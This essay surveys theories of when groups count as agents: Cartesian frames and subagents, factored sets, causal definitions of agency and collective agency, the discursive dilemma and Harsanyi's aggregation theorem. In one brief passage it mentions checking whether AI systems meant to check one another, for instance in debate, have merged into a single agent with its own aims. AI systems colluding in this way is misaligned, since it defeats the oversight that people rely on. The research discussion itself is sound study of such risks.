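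If Alice commits to making the decision herself, that removes the bottom row of her table. The two columns become identical, because Bob's taste no longer makes any difference. Merging them leaves one column with the rows "cake" and "pie", which is the team's table. The team is therefore equivalent to a committed Alice, who is an additive subagent of the original Alice. So Alice and the team are subagents of each other, even though their tables aren't equivalent, since hers has three different rows and the team's has two.

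Alice and the team each stand in this relation to the other, which we don't usually expect of parts and wholes. A finger is part of a hand, so the hand isn't part of the finger. In a partial order, the relation never holds in both directions between two different things. It doesn't hold in both directions between Ann and her crew, because the crew can ensure that the door opens and she can't. Alice, however, can already ensure everything that she and Bob can ensure together.

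We could restore the order by counting mutual subagents as a single agent. The mathematics allows this, since mutual subagency is an equivalence relation, but it would make Alice the same agent as the pair. It seems better to keep membership and commitment apart. Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team, but the team is not a multiplicative subagent of Alice. If it were, "leave it to Bob" would have to come up in the team's inner game, and whenever it did, the dessert would depend on what Bob wanted, but the team's choice always settles the dessert. The loop appears only because Alice is a subagent of the team by membership, while the team is a subagent of Alice by commitment. That counts against Garrabrant's single concept, at least for deciding who is part of whom.

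Garrabrant compares the option of leaving it to Bob with a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player chooses between options at random. Here Bob makes the choice instead of a coin. Garrabrant conjectures, informally, that two finite frames are mutual subagents exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding and removing options of this kind. The conjecture fails for infinite frames. He describes an agent with infinitely many options that gives up one, then another, and ends up with a table equivalent to its original one. With finitely many options, an agent that only makes commitments can't return to an equivalent table after a real loss, because every such loss leaves fewer distinct rows.

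### A stricter notion of "sub"

Category theory has a standard notion of one object inside another. The *subobject* entry in nLab, a mathematics wiki, defines a subobject of an object c as a monomorphism into c, where monomorphisms that differ only by a relabelling count as the same. For sets, a monomorphism is a function that never sends two different elements to the same place. The subobjects of c form a partial order.

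A commenter on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* objected that Garrabrant's subagent relation is looser than requiring a monomorphism between frames. By the commenter's calculation, a monomorphism is a morphism (g, h) in which g never merges two options and h reaches every state of the smaller agent's environment. Any frame with a monomorphism into D is a subagent of D, but some subagents have no such monomorphism.

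The committed driver passes the stricter test, but Ann fails it. Her crew's environment has two states, light and heavy, while hers has three even after we merge duplicates, so no single h can reach all three. Alice fails for the same reason. The standard notion would therefore give a tidier order by excluding the team members that the theory is meant to describe. A category theorist would expect "subagent" to mean something else, but that is a weak reason to change the definition. Still, the standard notion includes the driver and excludes Ann, which adds to the doubt that team membership and commitment are the same relation.

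Garrabrant and colleagues conflate the two notions in an appendix, where they describe the covering definition as requiring one morphism that reaches every state. Ann and Alice are both counterexamples. The slip doesn't affect their proofs, which allow a different morphism for each state. Cartesian frames have also been formalised in HOL, a proof assistant that checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. This guards against errors in the theory but doesn't extend what the theory covers.

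### What frames leave out

The driver's promise looks like a mistake, since she prefers the country road to the highway in every kind of weather. The theory can't express this, because the numbers in her table only label worlds and no rule selects a row. Suppose we add probabilities and make each kind of weather equally likely. The expected utilities are then about 4.3 for the seaside, 5 for the highway and 6 for the country road, so the promise lowers her expected utility from 6 to 5. If sun were certain, she would take the seaside road anyway, and the promise would not lower her utility.

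Garrabrant and colleagues list both additions as future work, and expect utility to be the easier one. Without them, the theory isn't enough to answer some of the questions they hope it will help with, such as whether a group's members share its values and how much harm a few members with different values could do.

Frames can partly represent time. A frame can treat "push the button every day for five years" as a single option, but Garrabrant also shows how to divide a choice into stages. In his example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Once Yosef has written the first digit, we can treat that choice as part of his environment. The later Yosef can't control the first digit, but he can make the third depend on both of the others. This gives him 16 possible plans, compared with eight at the start.

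The later Yosef is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier one, so on this account a person's later self is more like a member of a team than like someone bound by a promise. But we have to specify the stages in time ourselves, as a series of finer and finer partitions of the possible worlds.

Nothing in the frames favors one way of splitting a team over another, either. For example, the agent that decides whether Ann and Ben act alike is as much a member of the team as Ann is.

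### Factored spaces

In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview, Garrabrant explains that he was unsatisfied with Cartesian frames because they take too much as given. A frame starts from a product of options and states, which assumes that we can vary the agent and the environment separately. He wanted to derive that separateness from something more basic, which led him to finite factored sets. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restate the theory in terms of random variables in *Factored space models*.

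A factored space is a set of possible worlds formed as a product of factors, each of which is a separate source of randomness. The warehouse door has three factors: what Ann does, what Ben does, and how heavy the door is. They can have any probabilities, provided they are independent. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of Ann's choice contains only her own factor. The history of the number of people who push contains Ann's and Ben's factors, and the history of whether the door opens contains all three. One variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's, so Ann's choice comes before the number of pushes, which comes before the opening. Here the factors determine the order in time, so we don't need to specify it separately.

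Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The paper's main theorem is that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. (The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.)

This gives a reason to split the crew into Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann pushes on 60% of nights and Ben, independently, on 80%. When Ann pushes, the two act alike 80% of the time, and when she holds back, only 20%. So whether they act alike depends on Ann's choice, but Ben's choice does not. If Ben pushed on exactly half the nights, acting alike would also be independent of Ann's choice, but not if he pushed on 51%. The paper makes the same point with two coins. The reason holds only if Ann and Ben choose independently. If they talked beforehand, the data might support another division. In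 the interview, Garrabrant describes a similar way of telling natural concepts from contrived ones, and calls it a proof of concept.

Factored spaces can also represent coarse and fine descriptions of the same thing together, which causal graphs (the usual diagrams of what influences what) do badly. Suppose X is a set of many detailed measurements, Y is their average, and Z is Y plus some noise. Once you know Y, learning X adds no information about Z, and vice versa, but X and Y together are informative about Z. The paper shows that no causal graph can represent all three facts.

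In the interview, Garrabrant carries the subagent relation over to the new setting. C is a subagent of D if, once we know D's choice, we learn nothing more about the world from C's choice. He imagines a tight team that discusses everything on an internal platform and affects the world only through its official output. Once we know the output, we learn nothing more about the world from what one member said in the discussion. This resembles the short definition with ⊥, in which C affects the world only through D.

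But the new relation, unlike the old one, is symmetric. If we know how many people pushed, learning Ann's choice doesn't help us predict whether the door opens, and learning whether it opens doesn't help us infer her choice. So the opening of the door is as much a subagent of the crew as Ann is, with Ann's choice in the role of the world. Garrabrant acknowledges that the translation may have lost something.

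Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but he was trying to avoid making that choice. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's model of what its actions will cause, and a theory that defines time leaves less room for that idea. He said he was more confused about how to define an agent than before factored sets, but vaguely hoped that agents would turn out to be systems in which different notions of time conflict. *Factored space models* doesn't define agents or goals either, and suggests only that a theory of causes across levels may help us apply Dennett's intentional stance.

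## When does a group act as one agent?

Cartesian frames describe what a group can do, but not what it wants. In reply to Kulveit's request for a theory, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, offered a toy model that includes goals. She starts from a single decision and asks whether any goal would explain it.

In her model, a decision and the state of the world together produce an outcome, sometimes partly by chance. A decision shows intent if some belief about the world and some utility function over outcomes would make it the single best decision. Ties don't count, because otherwise an agent indifferent to everything would intend whatever it did. The belief may vary with the decision, so an agent can think the state of the world depends on what it does.

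Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and the outcome is the pair of faces shown. Both choose to flip. We can explain the first player's choice if she wants the faces to match and believes the other player will anticipate any definite choice and show the opposite. She would then expect heads or tails to lose every time and a flip to win half the time. The second player's choice has a similar explanation.

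The pair has nine joint decisions, and nothing outside it affects the outcome. If both players flip, all four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected utility is the average of the four utilities. That average can't be higher than the highest of the four, so whatever the pair wants, some definite choice, such as both showing heads, does at least as well as flipping. The pair therefore doesn't show intent, although each player does. If both had chosen heads, the pair would show intent too, since it might want two heads.

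The players pass only because each can believe that the other's choice depends on their own. Without that belief, a flip is worth only the average of heads and tails. The pair has nobody outside it to hold such a belief about, but we could easily add a spectator whose raised or lowered hand is part of the outcome. The pair might then flip both coins because it wants the hand raised and thinks the spectator will raise it only for a double flip. Almost any decision can be explained this way, so the model excludes very little once the outside world matters. Kosoy herself called it extremely simplistic, and thought a full version would first need a better theory of single agents.

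### What the agent would have done instead

A single decision can also be right by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would not have changed size for a wider pipe. A firm that sets the most profitable price is different, because it would have set another price if its customers had cared more about cost.

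They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse can head left or right, but with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right finds it 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change, perhaps from repeated trials, will then head left.

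Representing this requires two kinds of variable. Object variables record what happens on one occasion: which way the mouse heads, where it ends up and whether it eats. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which records the rule that determines its value. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. An arrow from the odds to the policy means that changing the odds would change the policy if the mouse knew about the change.

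Under this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater as before even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that an AI system's policy is generally not an agent if it no longer changes after training, but that the training process that produced it is.

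### From the members to the whole

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend this approach to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Their examples include a jazz ensemble with no leader and, more surprisingly, a market, whose buyers and sellers want different things.

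They first define a single agent. A rationality relation lists, for every setting of all the other mechanisms, the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function could adopt. They mainly use best response, which allows exactly the policies with the highest expected utility. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its policy is always on the list. With several agents, each policy may depend on the others. A solution is a setting in which every agent's policy is on its list, given the other policies. Under best response, a solution is a Nash equilibrium.

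Under this definition, anything counts as an agent. If we assign the rock a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number, all policies are equally good, so whatever the rock does is a best response. This description fits any behavior, so it can't be used to predict what the rock will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition excludes the rock but not something that responds erratically, which still qualifies under a constant utility function, so the choice of utility function also needs some restriction.

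To compare a group with its members, we need two models, a detailed one of the members and a simple one of the whole. Each variable in the simple model stands for a set of variables in the detailed one. One function, τ, translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and another, ω, translates interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if two routes always agree:

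- intervene on the detailed model, find its solutions and translate the outcomes with τ;
- translate the intervention with ω and find the solutions of the simple model.

Both routes must give the same probabilities, and the same set of possibilities if there are several solutions. They must also agree when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every possible change to the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the variable that stands for its joint choice is an agent in the simple model. (Whether the whole then causes anything that its parts don't is a separate question.)

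Sharing a goal is not enough to make a group act as one agent. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't communicate. Meeting at the near café is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the far café is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both go to the near café, neither would gain by going to the far one alone, so this is a solution under best response. Meeting at the far café is also a solution. A single agent in charge of both friends would always choose the far café. The detailed model, which treats the friends as two agents, therefore has a solution that the simple model, which treats them as one, lacks. Because the solutions differ, the friends are not a collective agent under best response.

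Jørgensen and colleagues, who describe this game with numbered options instead of cafés, show that the result changes under what they call first-mover rationality, where each player chooses as though the other will see the choice and respond to it. Both friends then go to the far café, and the pair is a collective agent. This reasoning requires a way to break ties, because if two cafés were equally good, each friend could pick a different one and expect the other to follow.

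By contrast, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* assigns decisions that serve the same utility to the same agent, so it merges a human and a robot that share a utility function. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix. The café example suggests that merging is sometimes right, depending on how the two reason about each other.

Groups that shouldn't count as one agent can also meet the abstraction condition. The two strangers in the mall, for example, don't affect each other with their choices of shop and café. Each picks what they like best, so together they pick the combination with the highest total utility, and they would still do so if their tastes changed. A model with one agent that maximizes the total is therefore a valid abstraction of the two strangers, while the same kind of model fails for two friends who are trying to meet.

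Dennett's lectern example suggests why the joint description of the strangers fails. The description is accurate, but it is no shorter than two separate descriptions and doesn't help us predict anything more. The same problem arises for the crowd at the embassy if each rioter heads for the nearest open gate. To show that the crowd has a goal of its own, we would need a case where describing the crowd as one agent leads to different predictions than describing each rioter separately. For example, some rioters might hold off the police at one gate, giving up their own chance of getting in, while others went through another.

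### The actor and the critic

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns from a numerical reward. One common design splits the system into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's only objective is a high prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's only objective is an accurate prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its objective.

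Suppose there are two actions and two states, and the reward is either 1 or 0. The reward is 1 with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. The first action leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and the second with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.41 for the first action and 0.76 for the second, so the actor takes the second. If we swap the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first.

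The actor always ends up choosing the action with the highest average reward. So a simpler model, with no critic and an actor that maximizes reward directly, gives the same result under every change to the states or rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this simpler model is a strong abstraction of the original, and that its single actor is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

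This settles a puzzle about incentives raised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One reasonable-looking diagram of such a system implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although intuitively it is. Kenton and colleagues traced the mistake to a diagram that didn't show the actor as an agent. They offered the single-agent model as another accurate description, but didn't prove that it was accurate.

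The result that the pair maximizes reward depends on the critic being accurate about both actions. The critic's score depends only on the action the actor takes. If the critic predicted 0.41 for the first action and, wrongly, 0.1 for the second, the actor would take the first and the error would not lower the critic's score. Each would be doing the best it could given the other, but together they would miss the better action. The detailed model rules this out by assuming that the critic's predictions are always correct. In practice, the critic's predictions become accurate for actions the actor doesn't usually take only with some exploration.

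### Parts that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a whole can't be an agent. Their Proposition 16 concerns a strong abstraction and one variable in its simple model, which stands for some set of parts. Suppose that:

- each part has an independent mechanism, meaning that its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms;
- the translation to the simple model loses no information about the variable's direct causes.

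Then the variable is not a non-trivial agent, because it never adapts. For any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model, some change to the detailed model produces each one, because the abstraction is strong. The parts follow the same rules in both cases, and the translation keeps their inputs distinct, so the whole responds to its inputs in the same way both times.

The second condition matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a doorman always admits members and always turns away guests. If the simple model records only that a person arrived, the doorman will seem to have become more welcoming when the share of members rises.

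So making a pile of rocks larger does not make it an agent. The proposition doesn't apply to committees, firms or other groups whose members adapt, which are the groups people disagree about. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help show that AI systems meant to check one another, for instance by debating, have not formed a single agent with its own aims. As with thermostats, whether a group of trained systems meets the first condition may depend on what the model includes. Their policies might be fixed once training ends, but not if the model includes the training.

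### Five countries vote on pollution

To try the theory on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on its own level of pollution, q. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where Q is the world's total pollution. The citizen gains from pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and loses from the total. The values of a, b and d vary from person to person. The interventions lower people's taste for pollution (a), as a tax or a campaign might.

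The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one agent, whose utility has the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². If every country responds as well as it can to the others, its level is

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into values of A/B for the countries, then tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared its predictions with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

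The countries used one of three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments make honest reporting their best choice, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the median of the levels its citizens want. Under random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides. The errors below are average absolute errors in q, summed over the five countries.

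| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was known in advance, because adding up utilities of the form aq − bq² − dQ² gives another of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly an agent of the kind in the simple model, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting has no such guarantee, but its error is still 88.6% below the baseline. That reduction also depends on the size of the interventions and the skill of the network, so it doesn't measure how close a country is to being a single agent.

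Random dictator did worse than the baseline in all five countries. But once a country's dictator has been drawn, the country has the goals of that one citizen and pursues them consistently. The model fails because it assigns a country one goal for any given set of tastes, while the country's actual goals change with every draw. A model that included the draw would presumably do much better. As with Kosoy's coin flips, randomness inside the group prevents us from finding one goal that explains what the group does.

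The low errors are also weaker evidence than they seem. Rearranging the formula gives A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q), so any five pollution levels are an equilibrium for some values of A/B, however the countries arrived at them. The network uses the tastes of all 1,000 citizens to set all five values of A/B. Its success shows that pollution depends on tastes in a regular way, but that could be true even if the countries weren't pursuing anything. A harder test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responds as predicted when its neighbors change.

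The largest agents Jørgensen and colleagues consider are countries, but their equations also let us treat the five countries together as one agent. Suppose D is the same for every country. The equilibrium levels are then the ones that maximize the sum of Aq − Bq² over the five countries, minus DQ². The countries' utilities add up to that sum minus 5DQ², because all five suffer from the total. So the world also behaves like one agent, which counts the harm from pollution at a fifth of its true size. On the behavioral view, this makes it a collective agent, even though the countries are rivals and none of them has its goal. All of them might be better off if it had a different goal.

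### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Each step so far involved a choice about how to describe the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition, in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behavior to pursue it. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

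The boundary of a person with a stick may or may not include the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model contains, as Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, and a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behavior, so we need some further principle to pick out meaningful goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

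Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. This seems right, and it agrees with the causal account, in which the actor and critic are two agents under one set of variables and a single agent under another. Abel and colleagues also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which is harder to accept. Some frames predict better than others, as Dennett argued, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose among them.

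The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where speed also depends on the frame, but a rule converts a speed in one frame into a speed in another. Abel and colleagues have no such rule yet, because they offer a philosophical argument and leave the mathematics of frames to later work. Causal abstraction provides such a rule when one description is coarser than the other, since both must agree about every intervention they share. The observer still has to choose the interventions and the standard of rationality. The friends in the café example are two agents if the standard is best response and one if it is first-mover reasoning. The choice of standard isn't up to the observer alone, because how the friends reason is a fact about them.

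In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related objection, that measures of goal-directedness reveal how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of it. They return to the example of the mouse and remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for finding cheese, so we can't tell whether the mouse is looking for it or wandering. Even with the cheese back, the mouse might want this piece, any cheese, or something yellow, and its path through one maze won't show which.

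Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a classifier's internal weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems don't store goals in any one recognizable form. The experiment is too small to show that in general, and they acknowledge that the second program may have been the wrong kind to detect the difference.

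Their objection applies with more force to groups. Measures for a single agent usually treat everything outside the agent as random, which fails when two mice are after the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second mouse has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and the second mouse may be reasoning about the first. To make the calculation manageable, the modeler has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing, which is much of what we wanted to know.

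Still, Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The voting study mostly meets that standard. Its errors measure how well a model fits some simulated countries, and a model that fits well would let someone predict the effect of a new tax.

### Walking together

Many philosophers would say that even a well-fitting model of behavior misses what makes people act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts John Searle's best-known example, in which people scattered around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance, and only then are they doing something together. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig concludes from this that collective intentional behavior is not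 just the sum of individual intentional behavior.

For Searle, the difference lies in the dancers' minds. Each dancer intends to run as part of "we are performing this piece", which Searle calls a we-intention. It belongs to an individual, so it doesn't require a group mind, or even a group, since someone could have a we-intention while hallucinating the other dancers.

The causal account can distinguish the two cases without knowing what anyone is thinking. If the rain stopped halfway, the picnickers would slow down and the dancers would keep running. If one dancer tripped, the others might adjust their timing. Searle's example defeats any test that considers only actual behavior, but Kenton et al. and Jørgensen et al. also consider how people would have behaved under different conditions.

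Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, gives a harder case. You and a friend are walking down Fifth Avenue together, and a stranger is walking alongside at about the same pace. Nobody bumps into anybody, each of you is doing what suits you best given what the others are doing, and all three of you know it. You are therefore in equilibrium with the stranger as much as with your friend, but you are walking together only with your friend. The abstraction condition had the same problem with two strangers in a mall.

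Bratman's solution uses only ordinary intentions, combined in a particular way. You and your friend each intend that the two of you walk. Each of you also intends that your plans for the walk fit together. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention. Finally, each of you intends to act partly because of the other's intention. If your friend stops to tie a shoelace, you have a reason to wait that you wouldn't have if the stranger stopped.

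Bratman's account is partly a claim about minds, but he identifies a shared intention by what it does. It coordinates people's actions and plans, and it gives them a framework for bargaining over the details. We could see these effects by intervening, for example by untying the shoelace. A behavioral test that included them could tell the friend from the stranger. It would fall short of Bratman's account mainly because it wouldn't show why you waited.

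It isn't obvious that one person can intend what two people do, since you can't settle the walk alone if it is partly up to your friend. The philosopher David Velleman proposed that each person intends to walk on condition that the other does. Critics replied that with two such intentions, it is just as reasonable for both to stay at home, which is the same problem as with the two cafés. One response is team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for "us" instead of what is best for "me" given what you do. Both friends would then choose the far café. Bratman's answer is that you can intend the walk if you can reasonably predict that your friend will go along with it, much as you can intend to sunbathe if you can predict sun.

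Searle thinks no arrangement of ordinary intentions is enough for a group to act together. He was replying to Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, who had proposed that members of a group act together if each intends to do their part, believes the conditions for success hold, and believes the members mutually believe this. Searle imagined business school graduates who have all learned that selfishness benefits humanity through the invisible hand of the market. Each sets out to get rich as their part in helping humanity. They meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they aren't cooperating. Jørgensen and colleagues might well accept the graduates as a collective agent, in disagreement with Searle, since they allow for markets.

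Tuomela later moved closer to Searle. He distinguished acting in the "I-mode", for one's own reasons, from acting in the "we-mode", for reasons that belong to the group and that all the participants share. Requiring shared reasons seems too strict for a legislature, where rival parties can pass a law together for incompatible reasons. Seumas Miller also objects, in *Joint Actions, We-Mode and I-Mode*, that the we-mode, at least as Tuomela describes it, can't be satisfactorily separated from an I-mode in which individuals favor the group. He argues that, to that extent, we should prefer an account in terms of individuals alone.

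These philosophers mostly ask when people act together, not when a group is an agent. Bratman aims only for sufficient conditions, and he limits his account to small groups without authority, such as two people singing a duet, which excludes an orchestra with a conductor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate hold that intentions belong to individuals even when people share them. So a firm could fail every test for shared intention and still be an agent in the behavioral sense.

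In an example from the *Shared Agency* entry, the United States increases funding for physics to win the space race, and a graduate student takes the money, does research on rockets and teaches engineers. The country's goal predicts where the funding goes, and the student's work serves that goal, but the student cares about a career and a mortgage and not at all about the space race. Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that such a group can have its own beliefs and goals. They see the difficulty as explaining how the group forms them when its members disagree.

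## What can a whole believe and want when its parts disagree?

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, borrow an example of a three-judge court from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges disagree on both points.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
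|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If the court adopted the majority view in every column, it would hold that a contract existed, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The court could count only the votes on liability and find the defendant not liable, or it could count only the votes on the two premises and conclude from them that the defendant is liable.

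List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can also arise from a series of votes over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most of its members oppose.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

Majority voting is only one way to combine judgments. List and Pettit prove that every rule fails if it meets three conditions:

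- it works for any combination of judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational (universal domain);
- it gives nobody's opinion extra weight because of who they are (anonymity);
- it treats all propositions alike, so that if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither (systematicity).

They call a set of judgments "rational" if it is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A complete set contains each proposition at issue or its negation, and a closed set contains whatever follows from its members. They prove that no rule meeting the three conditions always gives the group a rational set of judgments. This holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

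The court example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many supporters it has. Three propositions have two supporters each: "there was a contract", "there was a breach", and "there wasn't both a contract and a breach". The court must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. This implies that there was a contract, which the court did not accept.

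Larger groups with an odd number of members have the same problem for some pattern of votes. A group with an even number can fail on a single question, because its members can split evenly between a proposition and its negation.

So a group that wants rational judgments has to give something up. It might rely on its members' opinions being similar enough. This works if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Majority voting then always reproduces the judgments of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The three judges can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

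The group could instead require a larger majority. List and Pettit show that with *k* propositions, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted proposition, so even together those who reject one can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts them all, and since that member is consistent, the accepted propositions are too. For the court's three questions, the threshold is more than two thirds, which means all three judges must agree. They aren't unanimous on any of the questions, so the court wouldn't decide any of them.

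A group could also drop anonymity and let one person, such as a chair or a director, resolve conflicts. Courts and committees can instead drop systematicity by voting on the premises and deriving the rest. That requires agreement on which propositions are the premises, and people often disagree because one person may treat another's premise as a conclusion.

Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of their Own*, gives an example in which a group votes on premises and reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different premise, so all three oppose the purchase. But when they vote on each premise separately, each passes by two votes to one,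 so the company buys the device.

Pettit concludes that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way is a subject in its own right, with a mind quite unlike its members' minds. He doesn't think it has a collective consciousness. His argument assumes that the group keeps making decisions when its members disagree, since a group that acted only on unanimous votes would never have to overrule all of its members.

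The company's decision follows mechanically from three people's votes, but its view on a question doesn't depend only on their views on that question. This is a reason to credit it with a mind of its own. In a second court, judges 1 and 2 both think there was a breach but no contract, and judge 3 again thinks there were both. The judges' votes are still two to one against liability, but a court that votes on the premises now finds the defendant not liable. Someone who wants to predict the verdict needs to know what the court has decided about the contract and the breach, and will learn little from asking the judges whether the defendant is liable. By Dennett's standard, this is a good reason to attribute the beliefs to the court.

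Voting on the premises can also give members a reason to lie. In the first court, judge 1 thinks the defendant isn't liable but expects the court to rule otherwise. By voting that there was no contract, judge 1 can create a majority for that view, and the defendant wins. The court then officially holds that there was no contract, although two of its three judges think there was. Treating the court as an agent with beliefs works less well if its beliefs come from votes like this.

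### Adding up what the members want

Judgments of this kind are all or nothing, whereas people can want things more or less. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group can combine its members' utility functions into one of its own. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and it makes these assumptions:

- each member ranks lotteries by expected utility;
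- the group does so too, using the same probabilities;
- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

(As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, Harsanyi's 1955 paper used this condition about indifference. Other versions require the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer.) It follows that the group's utility function *u*₀ is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

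*u*₀ = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

An example with two members and three outcomes shows where the sum comes from. The first outcome has utility 10 for one member and 0 for the other, the second has 0 and 10, and the third has 5 for each. A fair coin toss between the first two outcomes has an expected utility of 5 for each member, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and the group must be too. The group values the toss at the average of its values for the two unequal outcomes, so it must value the equal outcome at that same average, with no extra credit for equality. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of outcomes, so the group's utility must be a linear function of its members' utilities.

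The theorem shows what follows if a group maximizes expected utility, not that a group must do so. It also doesn't determine the weights.

### Alice and Bob share a cake

Ngo thinks Harsanyi's result shows that expected utility is the wrong model for groups. In his example, Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each values every extra slice equally. They want to merge into a single expected utility maximizer. It will give all the cake to whichever of them its utility function weights more heavily. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care how the cake is divided, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to either of them.

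Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake. But, as with Kosoy's coin flips, an expected utility maximizer never prefers a toss to both of its possible outcomes. This follows from the independence axiom, which says roughly that if you like A at least as much as B, you must also like a coin toss between A and any C at least as much as a toss between B and the same C.

Garrabrant rejects this axiom. He argues that a rational agent should be able to lock in a value such as fairness because of an earlier agreement, or even a hypothetical one. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo says these arguments significantly influenced his view.

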